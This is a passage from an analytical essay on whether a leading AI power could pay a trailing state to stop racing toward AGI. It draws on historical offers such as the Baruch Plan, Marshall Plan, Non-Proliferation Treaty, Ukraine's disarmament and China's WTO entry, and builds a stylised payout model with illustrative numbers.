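Grinberg's questions help explain the American disagreement. Chip sales to China bring the American state little revenue, so by her reasoning the decision should depend on how quickly China could turn chips into military power. Triolo thinks China would do this slowly, if at all. He says the Chinese companies building the most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the armed forces. Supporters of the controls reply that a model trained to write software can also be used to look for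 weaknesses in an enemy's networks. If they are right, China could turn chips into military power within weeks.

The controls may also have made China more dangerous, as Liberman's third reason would suggest. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American AI companies use. Triolo warns that if Beijing believed those companies were close to AGI, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider. There is a precedent in the embargo of 1941, which denied Japan oil that its armed forces badly needed. Japan responded by seizing oil fields in South-East Asia and attacking the American fleet that could have stopped it.

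The Chinese refusals are probably better evidence of how states would respond to a payout than the American bans are. The bans show that a leader may hold back technology to protect its lead, but it could keep doing that while paying out money. The refusals show that a trailing state may turn down something useful from the leader, partly because the leader could take it away again. A state with no concern for relative gains could refuse a payout for the same reason.

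## How weaker states answered earlier offers from stronger powers

When China turned down American chips, it could make rough substitutes at home. Stronger powers have sometimes offered weaker ones far more than a product, usually in return for restraint or some other concession. Five examples are the Baruch Plan for atomic energy (1946), the Marshall Plan (1947), the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Ukraine's nuclear disarmament (1994) and China's entry into the World Trade Organization (2001). They differ in whether the stronger side was a rival or an ally, how good a fallback the weaker side had, how the deal would affect the gap in power, and whether anyone could enforce the promises.

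### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier and the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and license the rest. Countries could still build power stations, and many people expected atomic energy to bring cheap electricity and new medicines. In one respect this was more generous than an AI payout, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have ended up with a bomb.

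The Soviet Union objected to the order of the steps in the American plan for international nuclear control. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), it would first have had to open its nuclear resources to a survey. The Americans would have handed over their bombs last and could have kept making them until then. If the agreement had collapsed halfway, they would have known where to find the Soviet programme and would still have had the bombs. Henry Wallace, President Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, America's ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go ahead.

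The Soviet counter-proposal, presented by the delegate Andrei Gromyko, put disarmament before international controls. It called for the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. At the time, only the United States had any. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto in the Security Council. The United States found this just as unacceptable. In December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto stopped the plan from going further.

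Scholars disagree about why Stalin refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the conclusion of Boudreaux and colleagues that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance, which is what a neorealist would expect. But Stalin might have refused a fairer plan too. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway notes that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, show that they edited the Soviet proposals carefully and added international inspection after the Americans attacked its absence. Holloway does not take this as a sign that they wanted an agreement. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

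Inspection was a separate obstacle. Foreign inspectors might have found targets for an American attack, or weakened the regime by opening up a closed country. Stalin would have had these worries even if both sides had stood to gain equally. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 Truman's administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

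Stalin could refuse because he expected to catch up. Two American science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries might catch up within four years. American military planners were more confident, and one of their war plans assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. A state that overestimates its lead is likely to offer too little, because it underestimates what its rival can get by refusing. American and Chinese officials could easily disagree in the same way about how long a lead in AI will last.

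### The Marshall Plan

In June 1947, a year after Baruch's proposal, Secretary of State George Marshall proposed American aid to rebuild Europe and did not exclude the Soviet Union. This offer of money was closer to a payout than Baruch's proposal. Parrish and Narinsky (1994) used newly opened Soviet archives to reconstruct Moscow's response in *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947*. Moscow was interested at first. It urged Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia to take part, and Molotov took more than 100 people to a conference in Paris, far more than he would have needed just to refuse. A former member of his staff recalled that Molotov wanted something like Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime supplies, with no conditions that would bind the Soviet Union.

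Before the Paris talks on the Marshall Plan, Moscow does not seem to have minded that the aid might also help the United States. The Soviet economist Yevgeny Varga advised Molotov that America was heading for a slump that would cut production by 20%, and that it wanted to lend money abroad so that foreigners could buy its surplus goods. If Varga was right, taking the credits would have helped the Soviet Union's main rival out of a crisis. Varga did not advise against taking them, and Molotov's instructions for the talks left room for a deal. This is weak evidence against a strong concern for relative gains, since the Americans could have lent the money to other countries if Moscow refused.

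The talks failed over the conditions. Britain and France wanted a joint plan to coordinate all the countries' needs and resources. Molotov wanted each country to send the Americans its own list, and he wanted assurances that Germany would still pay reparations. On 30 June he received a cable, based on Soviet espionage in London, reporting that the British and Americans regarded German industry as the key to recovery and would oppose reparations from current German production. He walked out a few days later. His suspicions were partly right, since the British and French foreign ministers had both told the American ambassador in Paris that they hoped the Soviets would refuse.

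On 5 July Moscow told East European communist leaders to attend the next conference, disrupt it and leave with as many other delegations as possible. Within three days it told them to stay away. Czechoslovakia had already accepted its invitation, so its ministers flew to Moscow, where Stalin told them that the matter was "a question of friendship". According to the minutes, which Kaplan and Mastný introduced and analysed for English readers, the ministers assured him that they would do nothing against Soviet interests. Their government withdrew its acceptance on 11 July. Poland, which had also been keen to take part, stayed away.

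American officials at the time took the refusal as proof of Soviet aggression. Cox and Kennedy-Pipe (2005), in *The Tragedy of American Diplomacy*, put more of the blame on the West and think a more flexible approach in Paris might have prevented the division of Europe. Parrish considers the Soviet response mainly defensive. In his view, Stalin came to fear that American money would draw Eastern Europe into the Western economy and remove his buffer against another invasion. Narinsky agrees that control of Eastern Europe was the Soviet priority, but thinks the walkout was a blunder that gave the plan's organisers what they wanted.

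Narinsky also says that Soviet leaders treated international relations as a zero-sum game. In Grieco's formula, this would mean a high k. But the cables mostly show a fear of losing control over countries that Stalin already dominated, a loss he would have minded even if the Americans had gained nothing from it. The Soviet Union might well have accepted money from a richer, nuclear-armed rival if the money gave that rival no influence over Soviet allies or the Soviet economy. A trailing state could accept an AI payout on the same condition.

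Western Europe accepted Marshall Plan aid. Britain received about 26% of it, France 18% and West Germany 11%, according to Saylor Academy. The United States was already much stronger than these countries, but they did not expect it to attack them, and without the aid they faced hunger and a shortage of dollars for imports. If France worried about any country's relative gains, it was Germany's, since German armies had invaded it three times in 70 years. France still accepted a plan that would rebuild German industry. Money alone could not remove its fear of Germany, but later agreements addressed it. The United States promised in 1949 to defend Western Europe, and in 1951 France and West Germany agreed to put their coal and steel under a common authority.

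### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made military inequality part of the bargain. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals. All other members had to forgo such weapons and admit inspectors. In return, they received a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate on disarmament, with no deadline. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) traces the idea of exchanging technology for restraint to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953.

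About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is limited evidence that weaker states will accept a lasting military gap in return for benefits, because most of them had no realistic prospect of building a bomb and gave up very little. West Germany and Japan could have built one, but the United States had promised to defend them. The treaty also restrained neighbours, which mattered more to many governments than the great powers' arsenals. Argentina and Brazil, for example, joined in the 1990s, after they had begun to inspect each other's nuclear sites.

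Sweden is harder to explain away because it had a serious nuclear weapons programme, no formal ally, and the Soviet Union across the Baltic, yet it abandoned the programme and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Its military planners had come to think the money was better spent on conventional forces, and its leaders had some reason to expect American help in a war. The deterrent Sweden gave up would also have been small, since it had no hope of matching the Soviet Union.

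India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India called it discriminatory. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, two years after its border war with India, and India had failed to get a satisfactory guarantee of protection from the existing nuclear powers. Pakistan would not sign unless India did. Israel had hostile neighbours and had probably already built a bomb. All three had a dangerous rival, no firm promise of protection and some prospect of acquiring nuclear weapons. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

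The influence of civilian technology on these decisions is hard to judge, because states could sometimes get it without signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before the treaty existed, Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. Supplier countries responded by tightening their export rules, but in 2008 they exempted India from the main one, which gave it access to civilian nuclear trade while it kept its weapons. The reactor also shows how civilian technology can be put to military use, as shared AI models or chips might be.

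The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was easier to enforce against states without nuclear weapons than against those with them. Inspectors could check whether Sweden or Japan was diverting uranium to weapons, but nobody could force the five nuclear powers to disarm. Most members have stayed in the treaty, perhaps because they never relied on the promise to disarm.

### Ukraine's disarmament

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn 2022) counts 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 shorter-range weapons. By mid-1992 the shorter-range weapons had gone to Russia. In January 1994 the Ukrainian, Russian and American presidents agreed that the remaining warheads would go there too. Russia would compensate Ukraine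 for the uranium in the warheads with fuel for its nuclear power stations, and the United States would pay for the fuel and help pay to dismantle the missiles. In the Budapest Memorandum that December, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

This deal widened the gap between Ukraine and the country it had most reason to fear. In 1993 John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons to deter Russia. But according to Budjeryn, very few Ukrainian leaders seriously considered a permanent deterrent, and even those who wanted to disarm slowly mostly saw the weapons as a bargaining chip or a temporary hedge.

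Keeping the weapons was a much worse option for Ukraine than the size of the arsenal suggests. Ukraine had physical custody of the weapons but not operational control of the missiles, and it relied on Russia to maintain the warheads. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who helped negotiate the deal, thought an independent nuclear force would have cost Ukraine billions of dollars, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 47*. Ukraine then had hyperinflation and needed loans from the International Monetary Fund, in which the United States had the most influence. Its foreign ministry warned in 1993 that keeping the weapons would bring isolation and sanctions.

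Some people go further and deny that Ukraine had anything to give up. Richard Grenell, an envoy of President Trump, claimed in 2025 that the weapons had always been Russian. Pifer replied that they were ex-Soviet and that those in storage were in sole Ukrainian custody, according to Meduza's *Trump envoy claims nukes Ukraine gave up under Budapest Memorandum were Russia's* (2025). The question of ownership had affected the price when Ukraine gave up the weapons. Ukraine insisted that it owned the warheads because an owner could demand compensation, and Budjeryn writes that Ukraine regarded the fuel deal as recognition of its claim.

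Budjeryn adds two explanations that have little to do with power. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had no category for a new country that had inherited nuclear weapons, so keeping them would have made Ukraine look like an outlaw, alongside Iraq and North Korea, when it badly wanted to join the West.

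Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet weapons too, and comparing the three countries suggests that fear still mattered. Belarus, which continued to rely on Russia, agreed quickly. Kazakhstan hesitated until it had signed a security treaty with Russia in May 1992, then agreed while its president was in Washington to sign an oil deal with Chevron. Ukraine distrusted Russia most and bargained longest. Its fear led it to demand more in return, but it still agreed because it could not use the weapons to make itself secure without help.

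The material part of the bargain went well. Russia delivered the fuel on a schedule, according to Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex*, and the last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. The security promises failed. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine had asked for guarantees but received mostly commitments that the three powers had already made elsewhere. Its leaders knew this was inadequate, so parliament declared that it would treat an attack by a nuclear state as grounds for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but leaving the treaty in 2014 would not have brought the missiles back.

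Bill Clinton, who signed the 1994 agreements as president, has since expressed regret and suggested that Russia might not have invaded if Ukraine had kept its nuclear weapons, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Trump's Special Envoy Grenell claims nuclear weapons in Ukraine after USSR collapse* (2025). His suggestion assumes that Ukraine could have gained control of the weapons and paid for their upkeep. Robert Einhorn, a former American arms-control official quoted by Exchange Monitor, expects states to be less willing to accept weak assurances in place of nuclear weapons. A state trailing in AI would know of this example, and receiving its share of the money on time would do little to reassure it.

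### China's entry into the World Trade Organization

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, after 15 years of negotiations. At the time, the United States had much stronger armed forces and an economy about eight times as large. In May 1999, during NATO's war with Serbia, American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The US government called the bombing a mistake, but many Chinese people did not believe this. China suspended its WTO talks with the United States for a few months, then resumed them and reached the decisive agreement that November.

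China accepted demanding terms to join the World Trade Organization. It cut its average tariff from about 15% to about 10%, opened banking and telecommunications to foreign firms, and let other members use special protections against its exports for more than a decade. The United States did not have to lower its tariffs on Chinese goods. Those tariffs were already low, but Washington decided every year whether to keep them that way. Membership ended the annual review, which made China's existing access to the American market more secure.

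The deal was also easy to accept because China did not have to give up any weapon or technology. China already had about 20 nuclear missiles that could reach the continental United States, so if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, it had little to fear from American gains. It could also expect to grow faster than the United States, as it had for 20 years, and to turn some of that growth into military strength.

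China joined the WTO in 2001. Between then and 2024, its economy grew from about $1.3 trillion to $18.7 trillion at market prices, while America's grew from $10.6 trillion to $29.2 trillion. The United States gained slightly more in dollars, but China's economy went from an eighth of the size of America's to nearly two thirds. China's military spending also more than quadrupled in real terms over the first two decades. WTO membership was only one cause of China's economic growth, which had begun long before. But the deal China accepted left its rival dominant for the time being and helped China catch up later. An AI payout might not help a trailing state catch up, especially if the state had to stop its own AI programme to receive it.

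Security may not have been the Chinese leaders' main concern. The prime minister, Zhu Rongji, wanted foreign competition to force changes on wasteful state companies, and the Communist Party needed growth to stay popular. The Chinese records that might show how much leaders cared about catching up militarily are mostly closed. It is also unclear why the United States agreed. American business wanted the Chinese market, and Clinton argued that trade would make China more open. Few officials in Washington seem to have expected China to become a military rival so soon.

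The WTO's rules gave China some means of enforcement. When the United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, China and several other members brought a case and won, and President George W. Bush removed the tariffs the following year. Enforcement was weaker by 2020, when a WTO panel ruled against American tariffs on Chinese goods. The United States appealed, but the appeals body could no longer hear cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The tariffs stayed, though by then China was strong enough to retaliate on its own.

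### Comparing the answers

The table separates states that gave different answers to the same offer.

| Offer and weaker side | Stronger side | Fallback | Effect on the power gap | Enforcement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan: Soviet Union | Rival | Good: its own bomb within a few years | Would close it, but only at the end | Weak: American bombs handed over last | Refused |
| Marshall Plan: Soviet Union | Rival | Fair: slower rebuilding, with control of Eastern Europe | Threatened the Soviet sphere | Uncertain: Congress had not yet voted the money | Refused the conditions |
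| Marshall Plan: Western Europe | Ally | Poor: hunger and a shortage of dollars | Preserved the American lead | Fair: money came in stages | Accepted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty: most members | Ally or distant power | No bomb, or a costly one | Preserved it | Strong for inspections, weak for disarmament | Accepted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty: India | No firm protector, and a nuclear-armed neighbour | Good: its own bomb | Would preserve it | Weak for disarmament | Refused |
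| Ukraine's disarmament | Russia, which it feared, and the United States, which it did not | Poor: weapons it could not use, and isolation | Widened it | Good for fuel, weak for security | Accepted |
| WTO entry: China | Wary rival | Fair: market access under yearly review | Preserved it at first, then narrowed it | Fair at first, weaker later | Accepted |

A state's alternative to a deal predicts its answer better than its rivalry with the state making the offer. Ukraine gave its nuclear weapons to Russia, which it feared, because it could not use them, and China signed a trade deal with a rival because the deal improved on what it had. The Soviet Union in 1946 and India in 1968 could realistically build their own bombs, and both refused the offers made to them.

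None of these states gave up a realistic chance of matching a rival it feared. Ukraine had no such chance, and the WTO deal did not require China to give up its own. Sweden comes closest to an exception, though it gave up only a small deterrent. An AI payout that required China to stop competing would therefore resemble the Baruch Plan more than the WTO deal, even though it involved money. If the payout required only safer development, China would remain free to catch up and would find the offer easier to accept.

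Five cases cannot support much more than this. They are famous episodes, so they leave out offers that governments rejected in private or never made because they expected a refusal. The cases are also not independent, since Stalin made two of the decisions and the Non-Proliferation Treaty influenced Ukraine's. A refusal alone does not show that a state had a good fallback. Stalin's crash programme and the Ukrainian foreign ministry's warnings provide evidence from before the Soviet and Ukrainian decisions, but the evidence for China is thinner. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against learning mainly from the outcome of a single episode, since one large shock could have changed it, and suggest studying how the people involved reasoned.

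Three of the cases also involve nuclear weapons, which may be a poor guide to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, and they see no obvious point at which extra AI capability would similarly stop mattering. Stalin could become much safer than he was in 1946 without matching the number of American bombs. If AI has no such point, a trailing state might have to keep up with the leader to get the same protection, which would make giving up the race more dangerous but staying in it more expensive.

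## How large a payout would have to be

A trailing state that takes a payout and drops out of the race gives up its chance of winning. The leader would have to pay more if that chance were good, or if the trailing state expected to suffer badly under a dominant rival. The leader could pay less if a race looked likely to end in disaster. The formula below combines these considerations. Its numbers are invented for illustration, but it shows how a payout can fail at any size.

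### What the trailing state gives up

Let p be the trailing state's chance of winning the race. The loser ends up with wealth l and the winner with wealth H. The function u gives the value of wealth to a government, on a scale from 0 for having nothing to a ceiling of 1 for having more than it could ever use. T is the payout, and D is the cost of living under a militarily dominant rival. R is the extra loss the state expects from war or uncontrolled AI if both countries race. Racing is then worth

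p·u(H) + (1 − p)[u(l) − D] − R

to the trailing state. If it accepts the payout, it gets the money, but the leader will certainly dominate it, so accepting is worth

u(l + T) − D

The state should accept if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which simplifies to

u(l + T) − u(l) ≥ p[u(H) − u(l) + D] − R

The left side is the value of the money, and the right side is the value of the chance to win (including the chance to escape domination) minus the danger of racing. D differs from k in Grieco's formula because it measures what the leader could do to the trailing state, not how much richer the leader is.

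Suppose u(l) is 0.2 and u(H) is 0.95. No payout can then add more than 0.8. If D and R are both zero, the right side is 0.75p, which is always less than 0.8, so some payout is always large enough. If D is 2 and R is still zero, the right side is 2.75p, and no payout is enough once p exceeds about 0.29. If D is 2 and R is 0.3, that limit rises to 0.40.

The smallest payout the trailing state would accept also depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. One curve that fits these numbers is u(w) = w/(w + 4), with a loser's wealth of 1 and a winner's wealth of 76. The table shows this payout as a share of the winner's wealth.

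| Trailing state's chance of winning | D = 0, R = 0 | D = 2, R = 0 | D = 2, R = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 3.4% | Nothing |
| 20% | 1.5% | 14% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 2.6% | No payout is enough | 13% |
| 40% | 3.9% | No payout is enough | No payout is enough |
| 50% | 5.8% | No payout is enough | No payout is enough |

If a state loses nothing by being dominated (D = 0), the leader can buy off even an equal rival for about 6% of its wealth. If D is 2, the required payout rises steeply as the rival gets closer to the leader, until no payout is enough. Close rivals are the hardest to buy off because they give up the best chance of becoming the dominant state themselves.

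The leader would pay a lot to get its rival to drop out of the race. With even odds, a D of 2 and no extra danger from racing, each country values the race at −0.425. If its rival dropped out, the leader could give away everything except the 1 unit that a loser would have and still be better off, at 0.2. The leader would pay this much because it fears domination, but the rival has the same fear and so won't drop out in exchange for a payout.

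These results depend heavily on D. With even odds and an R of zero, a payout can be enough only if D is below 0.85, slightly more than the difference in value between a winner's wealth and a loser's. But D should also reflect the chance that the winner would achieve dominance at all, which Fearon thinks is small against a nuclear power. If the trailing state thought this chance was one in four, a D of 2 would fall to 0.5. The leader could then buy off an equal rival for about 23% of its wealth.

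### What extra wealth is worth

One hopeful argument is that AI will create so much wealth that countries will stop caring about their exact shares. Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, measures the value of resources on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling is worth the same amount. Suppose two countries each have half of the world's resources. If the total grows by half, a country that keeps its half share has 1.5 times what it has today, while one that grabs 90% has 2.7 times as much. On the logarithmic scale, grabbing 90% more than doubles the country's gain, but if the total grows a thousandfold, it increases the gain by only about 9%.

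This should make countries more cautious. Suppose trying to take the larger share could leave a country with no more than today's wealth. A country that uses the logarithmic scale would accept up to a 59% risk of that outcome in the first case, but only up to 8% in the second. Drexler adds that the possible harm from conflict strengthens the case for settling.

Drexler acknowledges that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic" for this argument. He also asserts that countries with unequal resources can still be secure against each other, but defers his reasons. If he is right, D is close to zero and a modest payout would be enough. If he is wrong, abundance could even make payouts less effective, because a state that already has most of what money can buy has little reason to give up security for more. Suppose AI makes the loser so rich that u(l) is 0.5 instead of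 0.2. A payout can then add at most 0.5, and with a D of 2, no payout is enough once the trailing state's chance of winning exceeds 20%, down from 29%.

This result would hold even on a logarithmic scale, where u has no ceiling, because the leader cannot pay more than it has. If it swapped wealth with the trailing state, the trailing state would gain 0.75, which would still not be enough if D were 2 and that state's chance of winning were above 27%. This limit is the same whatever the shape of the curve between a loser's wealth and a winner's.

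MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. The argument is convincing for resources alone. On the curve used here, a fifth of the total wealth is worth about 0.79, and a one-in-five chance of all of it is worth about 0.19. If the leader will dominate the trailing state, the guaranteed share is still better as long as D is below about 2.2. Above that, the trailing state should race, because a one-in-five chance of escaping domination is worth more to it than the guaranteed wealth.

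But MacAskill and Moorhouse's 20% includes power, and their bargain also commits the winner to respect the other country's sovereignty. The bargain therefore partly shares control, which changes the calculation more than any sum of money. Suppose the deal removes some fraction of D, the cost of domination. If that fraction equals the trailing state's chance of winning, the deal protects the state from domination as well as racing would, on average, and D no longer affects its choice. An equal rival that no payout alone could satisfy would then accept 5.8% of the winner's wealth, as long as the deal also halved D. If the deal removed a larger fraction, a larger D would make the state more eager to sign.

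### Promising to share while both keep going

In the bargain that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, each country promises to share with the other if it wins, so the deal works like insurance. It also differs from a buyout in that neither country has to drop out.

Both countries should want this insurance, whatever the value of D. Suppose the winner pays the loser 20% of its wealth. The winner's remaining wealth is worth 0.94 instead of 0.95, and the loser's is worth 0.80 instead of 0.2. A country is clearly better off with the insurance whether it has an even chance of winning, leads with an 80% chance, or trails with a 20% chance. D doesn't affect the decision because each country's risk of domination is the same with or without the insurance.

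D does affect how hard each country races after signing. With a D of 2, winning is better than losing by 2.75 without the agreement and by about 2.14 with it. The payment removes most of the difference in the value of wealth, but only 22% of the incentive to win. Two governments could therefore sign such an agreement in good faith and then race almost as recklessly as before.

The model by Abraham and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion once we separate wealth from security. In the earlier example, first place was worth 12 and second place 4, and a payment of 3 units ended the prisoner's dilemma because money could make up the whole gap of 8. The dilemma persists as long as the gap is above 4. If military dominance accounts for 5 of the 8 units, the winner could share the wealth equally and still leave a gap of 5, so each country would still do better to accelerate.

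Abraham and colleagues also study a race with many rounds, in which countries earn something from AI in each round before AGI arrives. In one version, each country chooses a pace and keeps to it until the end. If the chance of AGI arriving is 10% a year, and the other numbers are the same as in the earlier example, a country stays careful as long as doing so earns it at least 0.11 more per year than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50% a year, staying careful has to earn it at least 1 more per year.

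This suggests paying a trailing state for restraint every year, starting well before anyone wins. Such payments would be cheap while AGI seemed distant and would not depend on a winner keeping its word later. But they would have to grow as AGI approached, and might stop working when restraint mattered most. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a comparable problem in a model of competing AI companies, where inspections of research slow the race during development but make the final stage less stable.

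### How much the danger of racing helps

A higher R makes a payout easier to accept. The R of 0.3 in the table could mean that racing adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that the state counts as a loss of 6, three times as bad as domination. When D is 2, no payout would satisfy an equal rival unless R were above 0.575, which would require racing to add nearly ten points to the chance of that catastrophe.

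R includes only the danger that the deal removes. If the trailing state drops out and the leader continues at the same reckless speed, the trailing state gains little safety. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an agreed lead could give the leading country time to slow down during the most dangerous period, but the leader would have to actually slow down. The trailing state would therefore want a promise about safety as well as money.

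The payout also depends on how dangerous the trailing state thinks the race is. With a 30% chance of winning and a D of 2, it would accept 13% of the winner's wealth if it thought R was 0.3, and about 7% if it thought R was 0.4. Joint safety research that raised its estimate of R could therefore save the leader a lot of money. Warnings from the leader alone would do less, because the leader has an obvious interest in scaring its rival out of the race.

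The result of the race-or-pause model by Roussel and colleagues depends partly on C, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the benefit of winning safely. It also depends on the capability gap between the states, the winner's advantage W, and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% chance that a racing winner causes a catastrophe on surveys in which 38% to 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale.

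The model has four possible outcomes, called worlds. The table applies the model's formulas to a winner-takes-all race with fairly low uncertainty about the technology. It compares a pair of equal states with a pair in which the trailing state has a 12% chance of winning if both pause.

| World | What the states do | C, for two equal states | C, if one state is far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
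| Trust | Both pause if each trusts the other to, and otherwise both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the trailing state races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Subversion is the most relevant world for a payout. The leader is likely to win anyway and can be careful, while the trailing state sees cutting corners as its only chance. If C is 2, a state that is far behind races, and W would have to fall from 1 to about 0.66 to make it pause.

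A payout could reduce the parts of W that come from hostility and missed benefits, but not the part that comes from military advantage. That part could grow if the trailing state scaled back its own AI programme in return for the money. If military advantage makes up more than about two thirds of W, no payout will persuade the state in this example to pause. The model treats W as a single number, so we cannot use it to find out whether military advantage exceeds that share.

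Katzke and Futerman assume that domination is particularly bad for a state. They model states that care above all about survival and consider being at a rival's mercy as bad as human extinction. In their example, the United States could build superintelligence with a 10% risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese dominance. Since the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it prefers the 10% risk and builds. If it thought Chinese dominance was much less than half as bad as extinction, it would do better to hold back.

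A state that ranks outcomes this way could never accept a payout from a leader that was going to dominate it. The payout guarantees one of the worst possible outcomes, while a race leaves at least a small chance of avoiding them all. Increasing the danger of the race doesn't help, because nothing can be worse than what the state would get by signing. (The formula with R breaks down here, since it adds the harm from a catastrophe to the harm from domination, as if a state could suffer the worst outcome twice.)

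Katzke and Futerman are nevertheless optimistic about cooperation, because they have in mind a different bargain, in which neither country builds superintelligence and so neither can use it to dominate the other. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point with a calculation. Suppose a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning is good, and building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster. If the rival has paused, building brings a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 9, so the expected gain is zero. At any higher risk, a state does better to pause as long as its rival does. How bad it would be to lose the race makes no difference, because a rival that has paused cannot win.

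A mutual pause needs good verification, because a country that suspects its rival of cheating will again worry about losing the race. But a pause between equal rivals requires no payout, while a deal that lets the leader continue may require a larger payout than the leader can afford. The danger of uncontrolled AI is therefore a stronger argument for both countries to stop than for one to accept payment for dropping out.

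### The threat to attack first

In the table of payouts, a state with a 10% chance of winning would accept a small payout to stop racing, because racing is a poor alternative. It might instead be able to attack the leader's AI programme before the programme succeeds. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project promising military dominance would risk war with a nuclear-armed rival unless the rival did not understand the stakes, did not know how close the project was to success, or thought it could win the race itself. A well-informed state that is far behind meets none of these conditions.

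Suppose the trailing state has a 10% chance of winning, D is 2 and R is zero. It could attack, with a 50% chance of stopping the leader permanently. If the attack worked, the state would have a loser's wealth but no dominant rival. The attack would subtract 0.5 from the value of the outcome, whether or not it worked. Attacking is then worth −1.3 to the state, while racing is worth about −1.5. The leader now has to offer something better than attacking, so the smallest acceptable payout rises from 3.4% of the winner's wealth to 11%. If the attack had more than a 65% chance of working, no payout would be enough.

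The threat of attack has to be believable, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not eliminate a rival's programme, and that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be much more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

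A limited attack might be easier to threaten. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, describes options ranging from espionage and covert sabotage to, in dire circumstances, broader hostilities, including threats to targets other than AI projects. It also says that burying data centres deep underground to shield them would be very expensive. Katzke and Futerman expect a state might gamble on a cyberattack or a conventional strike in the hope of avoiding nuclear retaliation. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a war game do not have to live with the consequences, so this is weak evidence about what governments would do.

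Even a believable threat might not lead to a payout. The leader might instead spend the money on protecting its data centres, or threaten to retaliate. The two countries might also deter each other from racing at all, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest in *Against racing to AGI*. However, they warn that AI could make covert sabotage harder by improving surveillance. A trailing state that relied on sabotage would then have to choose between attacking openly and bargaining from a weaker position.

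The leader could also try to make domination less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might lower the risk of a preventive war by convincing its adversaries that it would not abuse a decisive advantage over them. For the example state with a 10% chance of winning, halving D from 2 to 1 would make racing better than attacking, and would cut the smallest acceptable payout from 11% of the winner's wealth to less than 2%. That saves a leader with 76 units of wealth about 7 units, so it could spend up to that much on reassurance without ending up worse off.

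Timing limits what the trailing state can get by threatening to attack. An attack has to come before the leader achieves dominance, but most of the wealth the leader would share arrives afterwards. The trailing state would therefore have to give up its best leverage before it received most of the money.

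## Whether the payments would last, and which benefits would shift the balance of power

The size of a payout matters little if the leader can stop paying once it has won. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides want a deal, but it fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing can prevent that side from doing so.

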